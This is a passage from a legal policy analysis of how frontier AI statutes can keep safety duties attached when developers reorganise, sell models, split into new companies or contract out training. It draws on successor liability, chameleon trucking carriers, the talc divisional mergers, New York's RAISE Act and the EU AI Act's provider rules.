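A purpose test gives fairly good notice to an honest company, which knows its own reasons. Its managers may still worry that a court will infer a bad purpose from an innocent deal, as Davis Polk argued about OFAC's advisory on sham transactions. An effects test can give better notice if the statute names the effect precisely, such as leaving a model above the compute threshold without a large frontier developer. A ban on anything that "undermines" the law would be much vaguer, and a court might hesitate to penalize violations.

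The purpose and effects tests differ most for ordinary reorganizations. P might spin off L because its shareholders want a separate investment in AI, with no thought of the safety duties. A purpose test would let L leave the upper tier with its model unchanged. An effects test would keep L covered, but it would also burden some genuine transactions. That burden seems acceptable if it means L must keep publishing a framework it already has. It would be much harder to justify fining P for a spin-off it had no reason to think was wrongful.

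A statute can therefore use the effect test to determine who owes the duties from now on, regardless of fault, and the purpose test to determine whether a company also pays a penalty for the period when nobody complied.

### Whether a general clause can replace definitions

A general clause appeals to a legislature that expects developers to change faster than it can amend the law. The House committee report on the 2010 tax provision argued that a system based strictly on rules cannot prescribe the right result for every transaction that someone might devise. But the committee wanted general standards "to supplement tax rules", and the tax code still has thousands of pages of those rules.

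A substance-over-form clause on its own would give developers as little advance guidance as the integrated enterprise test. Without a clear definition of the developer, a court would also have no standard for judging avoidance. The judges in *Gregory* could compare Averill with a genuine reorganization because Congress had described one. A laboratory that has always had an unusual structure may also never have carried out a transaction that a court could disregard.

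If a statute defines who is covered but has no substance-over-form clause, a company can argue that the legislature has already settled the question. That argument succeeded in both *Vogel Fertilizer* and Garland's case. A clause stating that the definitions are not exclusive would answer it. The clause would be most useful in disputes like the split training run, where the group has changed only which of its companies does the work.

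## Keeping duties attached after a sale, spin-off or closure

A substance-over-form clause does little when L sells its model to an unrelated company at a fair price, because the sale's substance matches its form. The buyer can still release the model, modify it or secure it poorly. To cover the buyer, a frontier AI law needs a rule about successors, the people or companies that take over a business, asset or activity and may inherit its duties.

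### The default rule and its exceptions

Under American common law, the buyer in an asset sale does not take on the seller's liabilities by default. This rule lets buyers value a factory without investigating everything its owner ever did. If the price is fair, the seller's creditors lose little, because they can claim the proceeds instead.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out four exceptions that most states accept:

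1. The buyer agrees, expressly or by implication, to take on the liabilities.
2. The deal amounts to a merger.
3. The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, which in most states means that they have the same officers, directors and shareholders.
4. The parties made the deal fraudulently to escape liability.

If P owns both L and N, and L sells its weights to N, the state could argue that N is a mere continuation of L. If N is independent and paid a fair price, none of the exceptions applies.

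Even if the state's argument succeeded, the exceptions would transfer only liabilities that already exist, such as an unpaid fine. N would have to publish a transparency report for its next release only if N itself were a frontier developer, and paying L's fine would not make it one.

The rules also vary by state. As of 2012, GAO found that New York and Illinois accepted only the four traditional exceptions, while California also recognized others. A Texas statute makes a buyer liable only for what it expressly agrees to assume. Federal officials told GAO that some companies seemed to incorporate in states where successor liability was hardest to prove. An AI developer could do the same unless the AI statute contains its own successor rule.

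### Continuity in labour, pollution and competition law

Courts have applied wider tests where a sale would otherwise defeat a public duty. In *Golden State Bottling* (1973), a soft drinks company had dismissed a driver, and the National Labor Relations Board had ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. The company then sold its bottling business to a buyer that knew about the order and ran the business much as before. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the Board could order the buyer to reinstate the driver and make both companies liable for his back pay. Justice Brennan reasoned that a buyer with notice could protect itself by paying less for the business or by getting the seller to promise to cover the cost.

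*Fall River Dyeing* (1987) concerned a forward-looking duty, the duty to bargain with a union. A Massachusetts textile firm, Sterlingwale, laid off its production workers in early 1982 and later closed. One of its former officers and the head of a major customer formed a new company, which acquired the plant and equipment and began hiring. The Supreme Court held that the new company had to bargain with Sterlingwale's union. It looked for "substantial continuity" between the businesses by asking whether they made the same products for the same customers, and whether employees did the same jobs under the same supervisors. The Court found continuity despite a gap of about seven months.

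The new company's duty also depended on whether most of its workers had come from Sterlingwale. In January 1983, when it had filled its first shift, 36 of its 55 workers were from the old firm. By April, slightly under half of its 107 workers were. The Court used the January figure because the company had hired a representative workforce by then. An AI statute that counted former staff would also need to set a date for the count, since new hires at a growing laboratory could outnumber the original team within months.

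Under Superfund, the federal pollution cleanup law, the current owner of a contaminated site can be made to pay for cleaning it up, as can whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped. *Bestfoods* (1998), the chemical plant case that allowed direct liability for a parent company, also defined an operator as someone who manages or directs activities specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. The Supreme Court sent the case back for further findings partly because one of the parent's employees, who held no position at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental decisions. By analogy, a court could ask who decided how to test L's model and when to release it, as well as who directed the training.

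EU competition law reaches a similar result through its concept of a single undertaking. In *Skanska* (2019), several Finnish asphalt companies had joined a cartel. Their parent companies then liquidated them and continued the business themselves. When the city of Vantaa sued for damages, the parents replied that the companies responsible no longer existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held the parents liable because of the economic continuity between them and the liquidated companies. It reasoned that companies could otherwise escape penalties by changing their identity through restructurings or sales.

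These tests work best when the whole business continues under a new owner. They would cover a company that took L's weights, engineers and computing contracts. They would probably not cover one that bought only the weights, although possessing the weights creates much of the risk.

### Trucking firms that reopen under new names

American trucking has the longest record of safety duties being lost when an owner changes companies. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates more than 500,000 truck and bus companies, most of which have six or fewer vehicles. When FMCSA orders an unsafe company to stop operating, the owner can register a new company and put the same vehicles back on the road. Regulators call these businesses chameleon carriers.

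In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Federal investigators found that the operator was a chameleon carrier, a company that registers again as a new company to evade enforcement. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered it off the road two months earlier. Until the crash, FMCSA had no process for spotting applications from such carriers, even if the new company gave the same name, address, telephone number and officers as the old one.

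FMCSA did not know how many chameleon carriers there were, because it would have had to investigate tens of thousands of applicants each year. GAO designed a cheaper screen that flagged a new applicant if it met two conditions:

- **Match.** Its registration details were sufficiently similar to those of an earlier company. GAO compared fields such as names, officers, addresses, telephone numbers and tax numbers.
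- **Motive.** The earlier company had a reason to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a bankruptcy.

GAO applied the screen to everyone who registered from 2005 to 2010, using records of earlier companies back to 1974. It then checked whether the matches were just coincidences or innocent reorganizations. If they were, companies with a motive would match new applicants no more often than other companies. For 2009, 0.58 percent of companies with a motive matched a new applicant (1,198 of 207,146), compared with 0.23 percent of those without one (2,064 of 910,160).

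The screen therefore detected real evasion, but it also flagged innocent companies. If companies with a motive reorganized innocently at the same rate as companies without one, about 470 of the 1,198 matches would have been innocent. That is why GAO described the companies as having "chameleon attributes" and said that only an investigation could confirm whether they were chameleons.

The number of flagged applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Most of the increase came from growth in applications, since the flagged share rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent. GAO also compared what happened to the two groups between registration and the end of 2010.

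| Outcome | Applicants with chameleon attributes (5,640) | Other applicants (320,597) |
|---|---|---|
| In a crash that killed or injured someone | 996 (18 percent) | 18,838 (6 percent) |
| Fined by FMCSA | 349 (6 percent) | 7,257 (2 percent) |
| Ordered to stop operating | 415 (7 percent) | 33,760 (11 percent) |

Crashes involving the flagged companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561. The threefold difference in crash rates probably overstates how much more dangerous these companies were per mile, because the rates are per company and don't account for distance driven. The flagged companies may have driven more, since a reopened business may start with trucks and customers, while many true newcomers leave the industry soon after applying. FMCSA was evidently not targeting the flagged companies, because they were less likely than others to receive an order to stop operating.

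### Why proof after the fact was slow

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every new bus company and, from 2009, every household mover. By May 2011 it had examined 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, though some of those were incomplete or failed for reasons unrelated to whether the applicant was an old company under a new name. Another 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet, and it suspected that some had done so to avoid the check. Freight companies made up 94 percent of the companies that GAO's screen flagged.

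Vetting worked better than later enforcement because applicants had to answer FMCSA's questions before they could operate. Once a company was operating, FMCSA had to prove that the company was the successor to an earlier one. A 2010 agency decision left unclear whether state or federal law set the test for successorship, so investigators collected evidence for both. Officials in the southern regional office told GAO that cases had gone from taking three to six weeks to taking six to twelve months.

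Owners also had simple ways to defeat a case under state law. In Florida, FMCSA had to show that the same people ran both companies, so an owner could avoid liability by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. In New York, the agency had difficulty if the two companies had operated at the same time, even briefly. The fine for a first evasion was $200 to $500, and applying for authority to operate cost $300.

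In an April 2012 rule, FMCSA settled the legal test by adopting substantial continuity as its own federal standard. The rule lets the agency stop a reincarnated company from operating or combine its safety record with the old company's. Evidence can include shared managers, drivers, vehicles, addresses and insurance, as well as the price the new company paid for the old one's assets. A January 2014 rule lets FMCSA suspend or revoke a company's registration if its managers have a pattern of avoiding safety rules.

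FMCSA also adopted GAO's screening method. According to GAO's follow-up, FMCSA began testing the method in June 2013 and extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight companies, in February 2016. FMCSA's planned single registration system opened to first-time applicants in December 2015, but the agency indefinitely suspended its extension to existing companies in January 2017 (FMCSA 2026). In April 2026 FMCSA was still preparing to propose rules under several registration provisions that Congress had passed in 2012.

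### The 2026 crackdown

Reincarnated companies were still a problem in 2026. After a deadly crash in Indiana early that year, FMCSA investigators reached the scene in about a day and traced a network of linked companies, several of which the agency shut down. The agency's head, Derek Barrs, said the crash was not an isolated incident, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA announces rapid actions to shut down ‘chameleon carriers,’ CDL mills* (2026). He and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced further rules at a press conference on February 20 (Transport Topics, *FMCSA Rule Proposals Target Chameleon Carriers, CDL Training*).

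In May the U.S. Department of Transportation opened a registration system called Motus. Applicants must scan a government identity document and their face, and a contractor checks the company's legal name, address, officials and ownership structure. The old system asked for little more than an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The department estimated that several thousand suspicious registration numbers were tied to fraudulent companies.

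In the autumn, Congress was considering two bills that take different approaches to detecting repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026). The SAFE Act would help FMCSA identify fraudulent applicants before they enter the market (Betham, *Federal legislation cracks down on chameleon carriers*, 2026). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately inactivate certain registration numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). Between April and September, the department's inspector general referred 20 cases involving truck and bus companies for criminal or civil prosecution (Garner-Bunch, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*, 2026). Some concerned reincarnated companies, while others involved offences such as falsified inspection records.

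Ten years of screening every applicant did not eliminate chameleon carriers, and it is hard to tell whether it reduced their number. The 2026 estimate comes from a press release promoting the new system and covers fraud in general, so it is not comparable with GAO's count.

FMCSA can check a trucking company when it applies for the registration number it needs to operate. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check, but N doesn't need to register before it runs L's model. Requiring a short filing before a company first trains or operates a frontier model would give the regulator a similar chance to check it. The company would state where the weights came from and which of its senior staff had worked for a covered developer. The filing should apply to every company above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, because companies could otherwise avoid the check by changing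 category, as the movers did when they switched to freight.

### Divisional mergers and the talc cases

A company can also separate its liabilities from its assets without a buyer. Texas law permits divisional mergers, in which one company splits into two or more and a written plan allocates the assets and liabilities among them. Delaware lets limited liability companies divide in a similar way.

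Johnson & Johnson used this method in October 2021, when about 38,000 people were suing, claiming that its talc powder had caused ovarian cancer. Its consumer products subsidiary split into two new companies. One received nearly all of the business, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which paused the lawsuits, while the profitable company stayed out of bankruptcy.

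Johnson & Johnson had signed an agreement to fund the talc claims up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion, to answer the objection that it had left LTL without money. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because this backing meant LTL was not in financial distress. LTL filed again with weaker backing in April, a little over two hours after the first case formally ended. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July because LTL was still not in enough distress.

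Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in Texas in 2024, through a new subsidiary called Red River Talc and a settlement worth about $8 billion to $9 billion. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan in March 2025. He found serious problems with how lawyers had collected claimants' votes and held that the plan unlawfully protected companies that were not bankrupt. The company said it would return to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

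All three rulings concerned bankruptcy law, and none undid a divisional merger. A frontier developer that divided itself might never need to file for bankruptcy, so the state would not have the same defence. Suppose L divides into LA, which gets the weights, chips and staff, and LB, which gets a little cash and every obligation under the AI acts. LB would owe a safety framework for a model it no longer has, while LA would argue that it is a new company that has never trained a model.

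The state could reply that a private plan can allocate debts but cannot decide whom a public statute regulates. That seems right, but LA would still have to fit the statute's definition of a frontier developer. The simplest solution is for the statute to treat every company that emerges from a division as having trained whatever the original company trained. The statute could also make them all liable for earlier penalties, so the state would not have to depend on a funding agreement like Johnson & Johnson's.

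Drafters also need to be careful with the word "transfer". Under Texas law, property passes to the new companies in a divisional merger without a transfer. If a court accepted that definition, a duty triggered by the transfer of a model might not apply to LA.

### New York's original clause and its replacement

New York's original RAISE Act bill, as printed by the State Senate, dealt directly with sales. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the act's duties. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the same clause in S6953-B, the version that lawmakers sent to the governor.

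If L sold its model outright to N, N would have been fully covered from the day of the sale, even if it had never trained a model and had no revenue. The original act had no revenue test. It defined a large developer mainly as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A later buyer would also have been covered, because the clause applied to any "person" who passed on the full rights.

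But L could easily have avoided the clause by keeping just a licence to use the model in P's products. It would then not have transferred all its rights, so N would not have become a large developer. Many sellers would want such a licence for ordinary commercial reasons. Weights are also easier to share between buyer and seller than trucks are, because the seller can keep a perfect copy. The clause followed the exemption for university research, so its drafters may have been thinking mainly of a university that sold its model to a company.

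The clause also left it unclear whether the seller, L, kept its duties for the model. Calling the recipient "the" large developer suggested that those duties had ended, but L would still have met the basic definition because of its past training and spending.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and its replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement repealed the entire original article, including the transfer clause. The remaining duty is to renew the disclosure statement when a model changes owner. Under the New York State Senate text, a late filing can cost $1,000 a day.

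| Situation | Original clause | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| L sells all rights to N | N takes on the duties | L files again; N is not a frontier developer |
| L sells the model but keeps a licence | N is not covered | L files again; N is not a frontier developer |
| L keeps ownership and grants N an exclusive licence | N is not covered | Probably no filing for a transfer |
| L is below the revenue threshold when it sells | N takes on the duties if L transfers all rights | No filing |

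The two approaches would work better together, because the state would learn from a filing that a model has been transferred, and a transfer clause would give someone a duty to look after it. The clause should apply when a buyer gets the practical ability to modify, release or resell the model, regardless of what the seller keeps.

### When the team and a licence move

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI laboratory Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under new management and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

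Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Under UK law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. In September 2024 the authority found that Inflection's team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to an enterprise that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially.

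Google has made similar deals. In August 2024 it hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed the company's technology. In July 2025 it paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its leaders. Days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its business and most of its staff.

If L made such a deal with an outside company, M, L would remain a frontier developer in California and New York, as it would after a sale. L would still have to follow its safety framework, but most of the people who knew how would have left. M would have those people and a copy of the model, but would owe no duties for that model. If M were a start-up with little revenue, it could train its next model with the same team and owe only the basic duties.

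The British authority considered the staff and the licence together, which is a good starting point. A rule based on staff alone would be too broad, because engineers often change employers and a laboratory might hesitate to hire someone whose arrival could bring new legal duties. A company should become a successor only if it takes a substantial part of the development team and either gets rights to the model or continues the same project. This rule would not cover a team that left with only its knowledge, but that team would have to train a new model, and the compute threshold would then apply.

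### Which duties should go where

The cases suggest separating duties according to who can perform them.

| Duty | Who should owe it after the deal |
|---|---|
| Secure the weights, report incidents and publish a report before release | Whoever holds the weights and can modify or release the model |
| Assess the risks of internal use | Each company that uses the model internally |
| Maintain a framework for the next model | The company that takes the team and continues development |
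| Pay penalties for earlier violations | The seller, and also a buyer that is related to it or knew of the violation |
| Keep test results and safety records | The seller, with a copy for the buyer |
| Protect staff who report dangers | Both companies, for people who moved between them |

The duties in the first row should follow only unreleased weights, or rights broader than those the public already has. If a developer publishes its weights, thousands of people can modify the model, and most of them could not run a safety programme.

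A seller that keeps a copy should keep its duties for that copy. The seller may not know what happens to the buyer's version, particularly after further training. Governor Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, sensibly proposed that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer could report an incident and describe the limits of its own knowledge. The amended act's reporting section does not include this proposal.

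Making buyers pay for earlier violations is harder to justify. *Golden State Bottling* supports it when the buyer knew about the violation, and the law could require the seller to disclose any open investigation before the sale. State penalties of a few million dollars would be small compared with the price of a frontier model. A buyer that asked about violations and received false answers should not have to pay for them, but it should still be bound by the future duties.

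An effects test would keep L in its previous tier after a spin-off, but the statute also has to specify for how long. The duties could last as long as L operates or develops a model that was covered before the spin-off. The regulator could reduce them once L shows that it has retired the model or that the model no longer poses a serious risk.

If L closes and nobody continues its business, nobody is left to perform the duties, even under a continuity test. But L's weights might remain on a cloud provider's servers or pass to a lender. Before dissolving, L should have to tell the state and either delete the weights or transfer them to a company that accepts the duties.

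If L goes bankrupt first, the court may sell the weights to pay creditors. American bankruptcy courts can often sell assets free of claims against the previous owner, which could protect the buyer from L's unpaid penalties. But such a sale should not remove a duty that the statute places directly on whoever holds the weights, because that duty would be the buyer's own.

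## Assigning duties when contractors, partners or cloud providers do the work

Successor rules apply once a model is transferred, but unrelated companies can also divide the development work from the start. Suppose company P specifies a model and pays for it, company K trains it under contract, a cloud provider supplies the chips, and company R releases a product built on the finished model. The training run takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations. None of these companies owns a share in another, so an ownership test cannot identify which of them is the developer.

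### What "initiated the training" could mean

California and New York cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. K has trained this model under any reading of that phrase. Whether P initiated the training depends on which of three meanings a court gives "initiated".

- **Starting the run.** The company whose staff launch the training job initiates it. Only K is then a frontier developer.
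- **Ordering the run.** The company that decides the run should happen, and engages someone to do it, initiates it. P and K can then both be frontier developers.
- **Helping to bring the run about.** Anyone without whom the run would not have started initiates it. This could include the cloud provider, P's investors and even R, if P ordered the model because R had promised to use it.

The broadest meaning is the least plausible. In the findings that AGORA reproduces, California's legislature connected safety to the care developers take in "their development and deployment of frontier models", and a bank that lends P money neither develops nor deploys such models.

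It is less clear whether "initiated" means starting the training or ordering it. The condition in California and New York that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power favours starting. "Has used" fits a company that has trained a model, and "intends to use" fits one that has initiated the training but not finished it. The legislatures were probably thinking of a single developer's run rather than of customers and contractors.

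Illinois's present tense, by contrast, favours reading "initiates" as ordering a training run. A company halfway through a run already "trains" the model, so "initiates" would add almost nothing if it meant only starting the run. The same contract could therefore make P a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

In California and New York, P's position also depends on who rents the chips. If P rents them in its own name and gives K's engineers access, P will have a hard time denying that it used them. If K rents them and charges P a fixed price for a finished model, P's denial is more credible. The lawyers can switch from one arrangement to the other without changing how the model is trained.

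R is not a frontier developer on either of the narrower readings, even if it offers the model to millions of people, because the state acts assign duties based on training and R did no training.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act ties duties to the release of a model. It regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly what the state acts call a foundation model. A provider is a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

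The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to shared work. If one company has another develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the company that ordered it is the provider, so P is the provider and K is not. The European Commission (2025) also counts the model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, including work done on the provider's behalf. P may therefore have to notify the Commission before K has finished training, because a provider must do so within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold.

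P remains the model's provider if it supplies the model to R in the EU. R may become the provider of an AI *system*, meaning a product built on the model, and have separate duties. The one exception is when P first supplies the model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but R puts it into a product for EU customers. R then becomes the model's provider.

| Company | State acts, if "initiated" means starting | State acts, if "initiated" means ordering | EU AI Act |
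|---|---|---|---|
| P, which orders the model | Not covered | Covered, if it also "used" the computing power where that is required | Provider |
| K, which trains it | Covered | Covered | Not a provider |
| Cloud provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not a provider |
| R, which releases a product | Not covered | Not covered | Provider of the system, or of the model if P excluded the EU |

The European definition settles P's status with the phrase "has developed", but it applies only if the model reaches the market, and a developer might use its most capable model only inside the company. The Commission treats internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) therefore argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is out of scope. A model used purely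 for internal research could still be out of scope. The state acts cover such a model as soon as someone trains it, which seems better for risks such as theft of the weights. An American drafter could borrow "has developed" without making release a condition.

### Later modifiers and the one-third rule

Suppose R obtains the weights and trains the model further. The Commission considers R the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

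For a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 6 × 10^25. R would fall below it with 5 × 10^25 operations and above it with 7 × 10^25. But the Commission accepts estimates of computing power with a 30 percent margin of error. If P reports 1.8 × 10^26, the true figure could be from 1.26 to 2.34 × 10^26, which puts the threshold between 4.2 and 7.8 × 10^25, a range that includes both of R's figures.

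If R cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. R has good reason to ask for the figure, because the threshold would be 18 times higher if R knew it.

A modifier must document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the act does not settle who must comply after a modification, and recommends that companies address this in their contracts. Companies can agree by contract who pays for compliance, but their agreement doesn't bind the regulator.

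The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data takes more computing power to add to a larger model. The drawback is that the threshold rises with the size of the original. If P's model had taken 10^27 operations, R could use 3 × 10^26 to modify it, three times the American threshold for a frontier model, without reaching the Commission's one-third threshold. In California, R would very probably be a frontier developer in its own right. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would at first have covered any version of a covered model that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the size of the original.

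Neither threshold works well for dangerous changes that take little compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that modest further work on a highly capable model can substantially alter what it can do. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing to help with weapons might take a tiny fraction of the compute either threshold requires. The European Commission's general test, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover such fine-tuning, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

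The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, after the guidelines appeared. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the amendments as mainly postponing rules for high-risk AI systems and simplifying overlaps with other laws, and lists no change to who counts as a model's provider. Later answers from the Commission's AI Office discuss modification in terms of both the degree of change and operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission had already named control of the weights as important in deciding who modified a model. If R fine-tunes through an online service while P keeps the weights, P may count as the one making the change.

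The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The guidelines are not binding, so a company that denies being the provider could still take the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

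### Workers supplied by an agency

American pension law had to deal with employers who contracted work out. After Congress stopped doctors from placing their staff in a partly owned firm, a doctor could still hire nurses from an agency in which he owned nothing. A 1982 law therefore counts an agency's worker as the customer's own employee, for the purpose of testing whether the customer's pension plan is fair, if three conditions are met:

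1. The customer has an agreement with the agency.
2. The worker has served the customer on a substantially full-time basis for at least a year.
3. The worker is under the customer's primary direction or control.

Congress added the control condition in 1996. Until then, the test was whether employees had historically done that kind of work in the customer's line of business. The older test would suit frontier AI fairly well, because developers have nearly always trained their own models. K's work would count as P's without anyone having to prove who gave the daily instructions. But the older test would become harder to apply if contract training became common.

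The law also has a safe harbour for customers whose agency gives its workers a generous pension, as long as those workers make up no more than a fifth of the customer's lower-paid workforce. An AI statute could similarly let P rely on K's safety framework if K is itself a large frontier developer and has agreed to cover the model.

Microsoft's dispute with its temporary workers had a comparable result, although it depended on the ordinary legal meaning of "employee" rather than the 1982 rule. Around 1990 the IRS found that Microsoft had wrongly treated some of its staff as freelancers. Microsoft moved many of them to temporary employment agencies and still denied them benefits such as discounted shares. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that workers on an agency's payroll could still be Microsoft's employees. Microsoft agreed to pay about $97 million in 2000, eight years after the workers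 sued.

### Joint employers

The integrated enterprise test determines whether related companies count as one employer. A joint-employer test determines whether two independent companies both employ the same worker, so it fits P and K better.

In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board decided that Browning-Ferris, which ran a recycling plant in California, jointly employed the sorters that a staffing agency supplied. Browning-Ferris controlled the speed of the conveyor belts, could reject workers and did not let the agency pay them more than Browning-Ferris paid its own comparable staff. The Board also held that a company's right to control workers counts toward joint employment even if the company has never used it.

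The test has changed repeatedly since. In 2020 the Board adopted a rule that required a company to exercise substantial, direct control. In 2023 it issued a broader rule under which unused rights of control would again have been enough. A federal court in Texas struck down that rule in March 2024, before it took effect. The original dispute began with a union's petition in 2013 and was still unresolved in 2022, when an appeals court sent it back to the Board.

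Suppose P's contract lets it halt K's training run, but P never does. P could argue under the 2020 rule that it isn't responsible, but that argument would be much weaker under the 2015 decision. In a safety law, an unused right should count toward responsibility, because someone has to decide in advance what would justify stopping a run, and P holds that power whether or not it acts. The Board's reversals are also a reason to put the test in the statute.

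When regulators deal only with the direct employer, the company that hired the contractor may face no penalty. In February 2023 the US Department of Labor announced that Packers Sanitation Services, a cleaning contractor, had paid $1.5 million for employing at least 102 children on dangerous night shifts in slaughterhouses. The department did not fine the meat companies that owned the plants.

### Duties that a contract cannot pass on

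Under tort law, a company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. But some duties are "non-delegable", which means the company may hire someone else to do the work but remains responsible if that person does it badly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver hit another car when her brakes failed, about three months after a mechanic had negligently overhauled them. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the California Supreme Court held her liable because the duty to keep a car's brakes in working order is non-delegable. The injured person in such a case can claim against the driver without pursuing the mechanic, and the driver can try to recover the money from the mechanic.

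Courts do allow some safety duties to be delegated. In 2011 the same court held that US Airways, by hiring a contractor to maintain an airport conveyor, had delegated its duty under state safety regulations to protect the contractor's workers. A worker whose arm had been caught in the unguarded conveyor therefore could not recover damages from the airline. A legislature that wants P to remain responsible for K's security and testing should state that those duties are non-delegable.

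Such a clause would help only if P already owed the duties. If "initiated" means "started the run", P has no duties to delegate.

### Joint ventures with no majority owner

Suppose three companies, each with $300 million in revenue, own equal thirds of a laboratory, J, that has no sales. Every major decision needs all three votes. A 50 percent ownership rule would count none of their revenue toward J's size. A 25 percent rule would count all of it, but would miss five owners with 20 percent each.

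Under EU merger law, companies jointly control a venture if each can block its strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. An AI statute could similarly count the revenue of every owner with a veto over training or release, whatever its stake. Ordinary investor protections, such as a vote on selling the company, would not qualify as such a veto.

European competition law has also made both parent companies of a joint venture pay when neither had a majority. Dow and DuPont each owned half of a synthetic rubber venture that joined a cartel. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision to hold both responsible, because each had in fact exercised decisive influence over the venture.

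The three companies might not set up a separate firm, and each could instead contribute 0.6 × 10^26 operations from its own data centre to a shared model. The New York and Illinois definitions of a person include a "joint venture", which would make the three companies one developer that used 1.8 × 10^26 operations. In California, each could argue that it had stayed under the threshold, as L1 and L2 could inside a single group.

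Casper and colleagues would let one "developer" include several legal entities in formal partnership to prevent this. Their definition does not cover companies that cooperate without a contract, for example by publishing a half-trained model for the next company to continue. They suggest counting anything the same developer released openly within about the previous six months, but that does not help here because companies without a formal partnership are not the same developer.

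When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium itself as the provider instead. A regulator then knows whom to contact. But the coordinator might be a small nonprofit that has never held the model's weights and could not secure them. In that case, the members with the data centres should owe the security duties.

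### Models trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose L trains a teacher with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, uses another 0.1 × 10^26 to generate private training data, and trains the student with 0.6 × 10^26. The Commission's guidelines count the data generation and the student's training but not the teacher's, for a total of 0.7 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues would count all three, for a total of 1.6 × 10^26.

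The difference determines whether anyone is covered under the American threshold of 10^26, but it would not matter here under Europe's threshold of 10^25, since both totals are far above it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how much narrow accounting can omit. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the model from which DeepSeek-V3 had been distilled.

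Counting the teacher's computing power toward the student's total is harder to justify when the two belong to unrelated companies. If T, a start-up, pays to query L's model and trains on the answers, Casper and colleagues would have T count the computing power behind those answers, by estimate if necessary. But T did not pay for L's training run and cannot audit it. Counting that run would also classify any firm that trained a small model on a few thousand of L's answers as a frontier developer.

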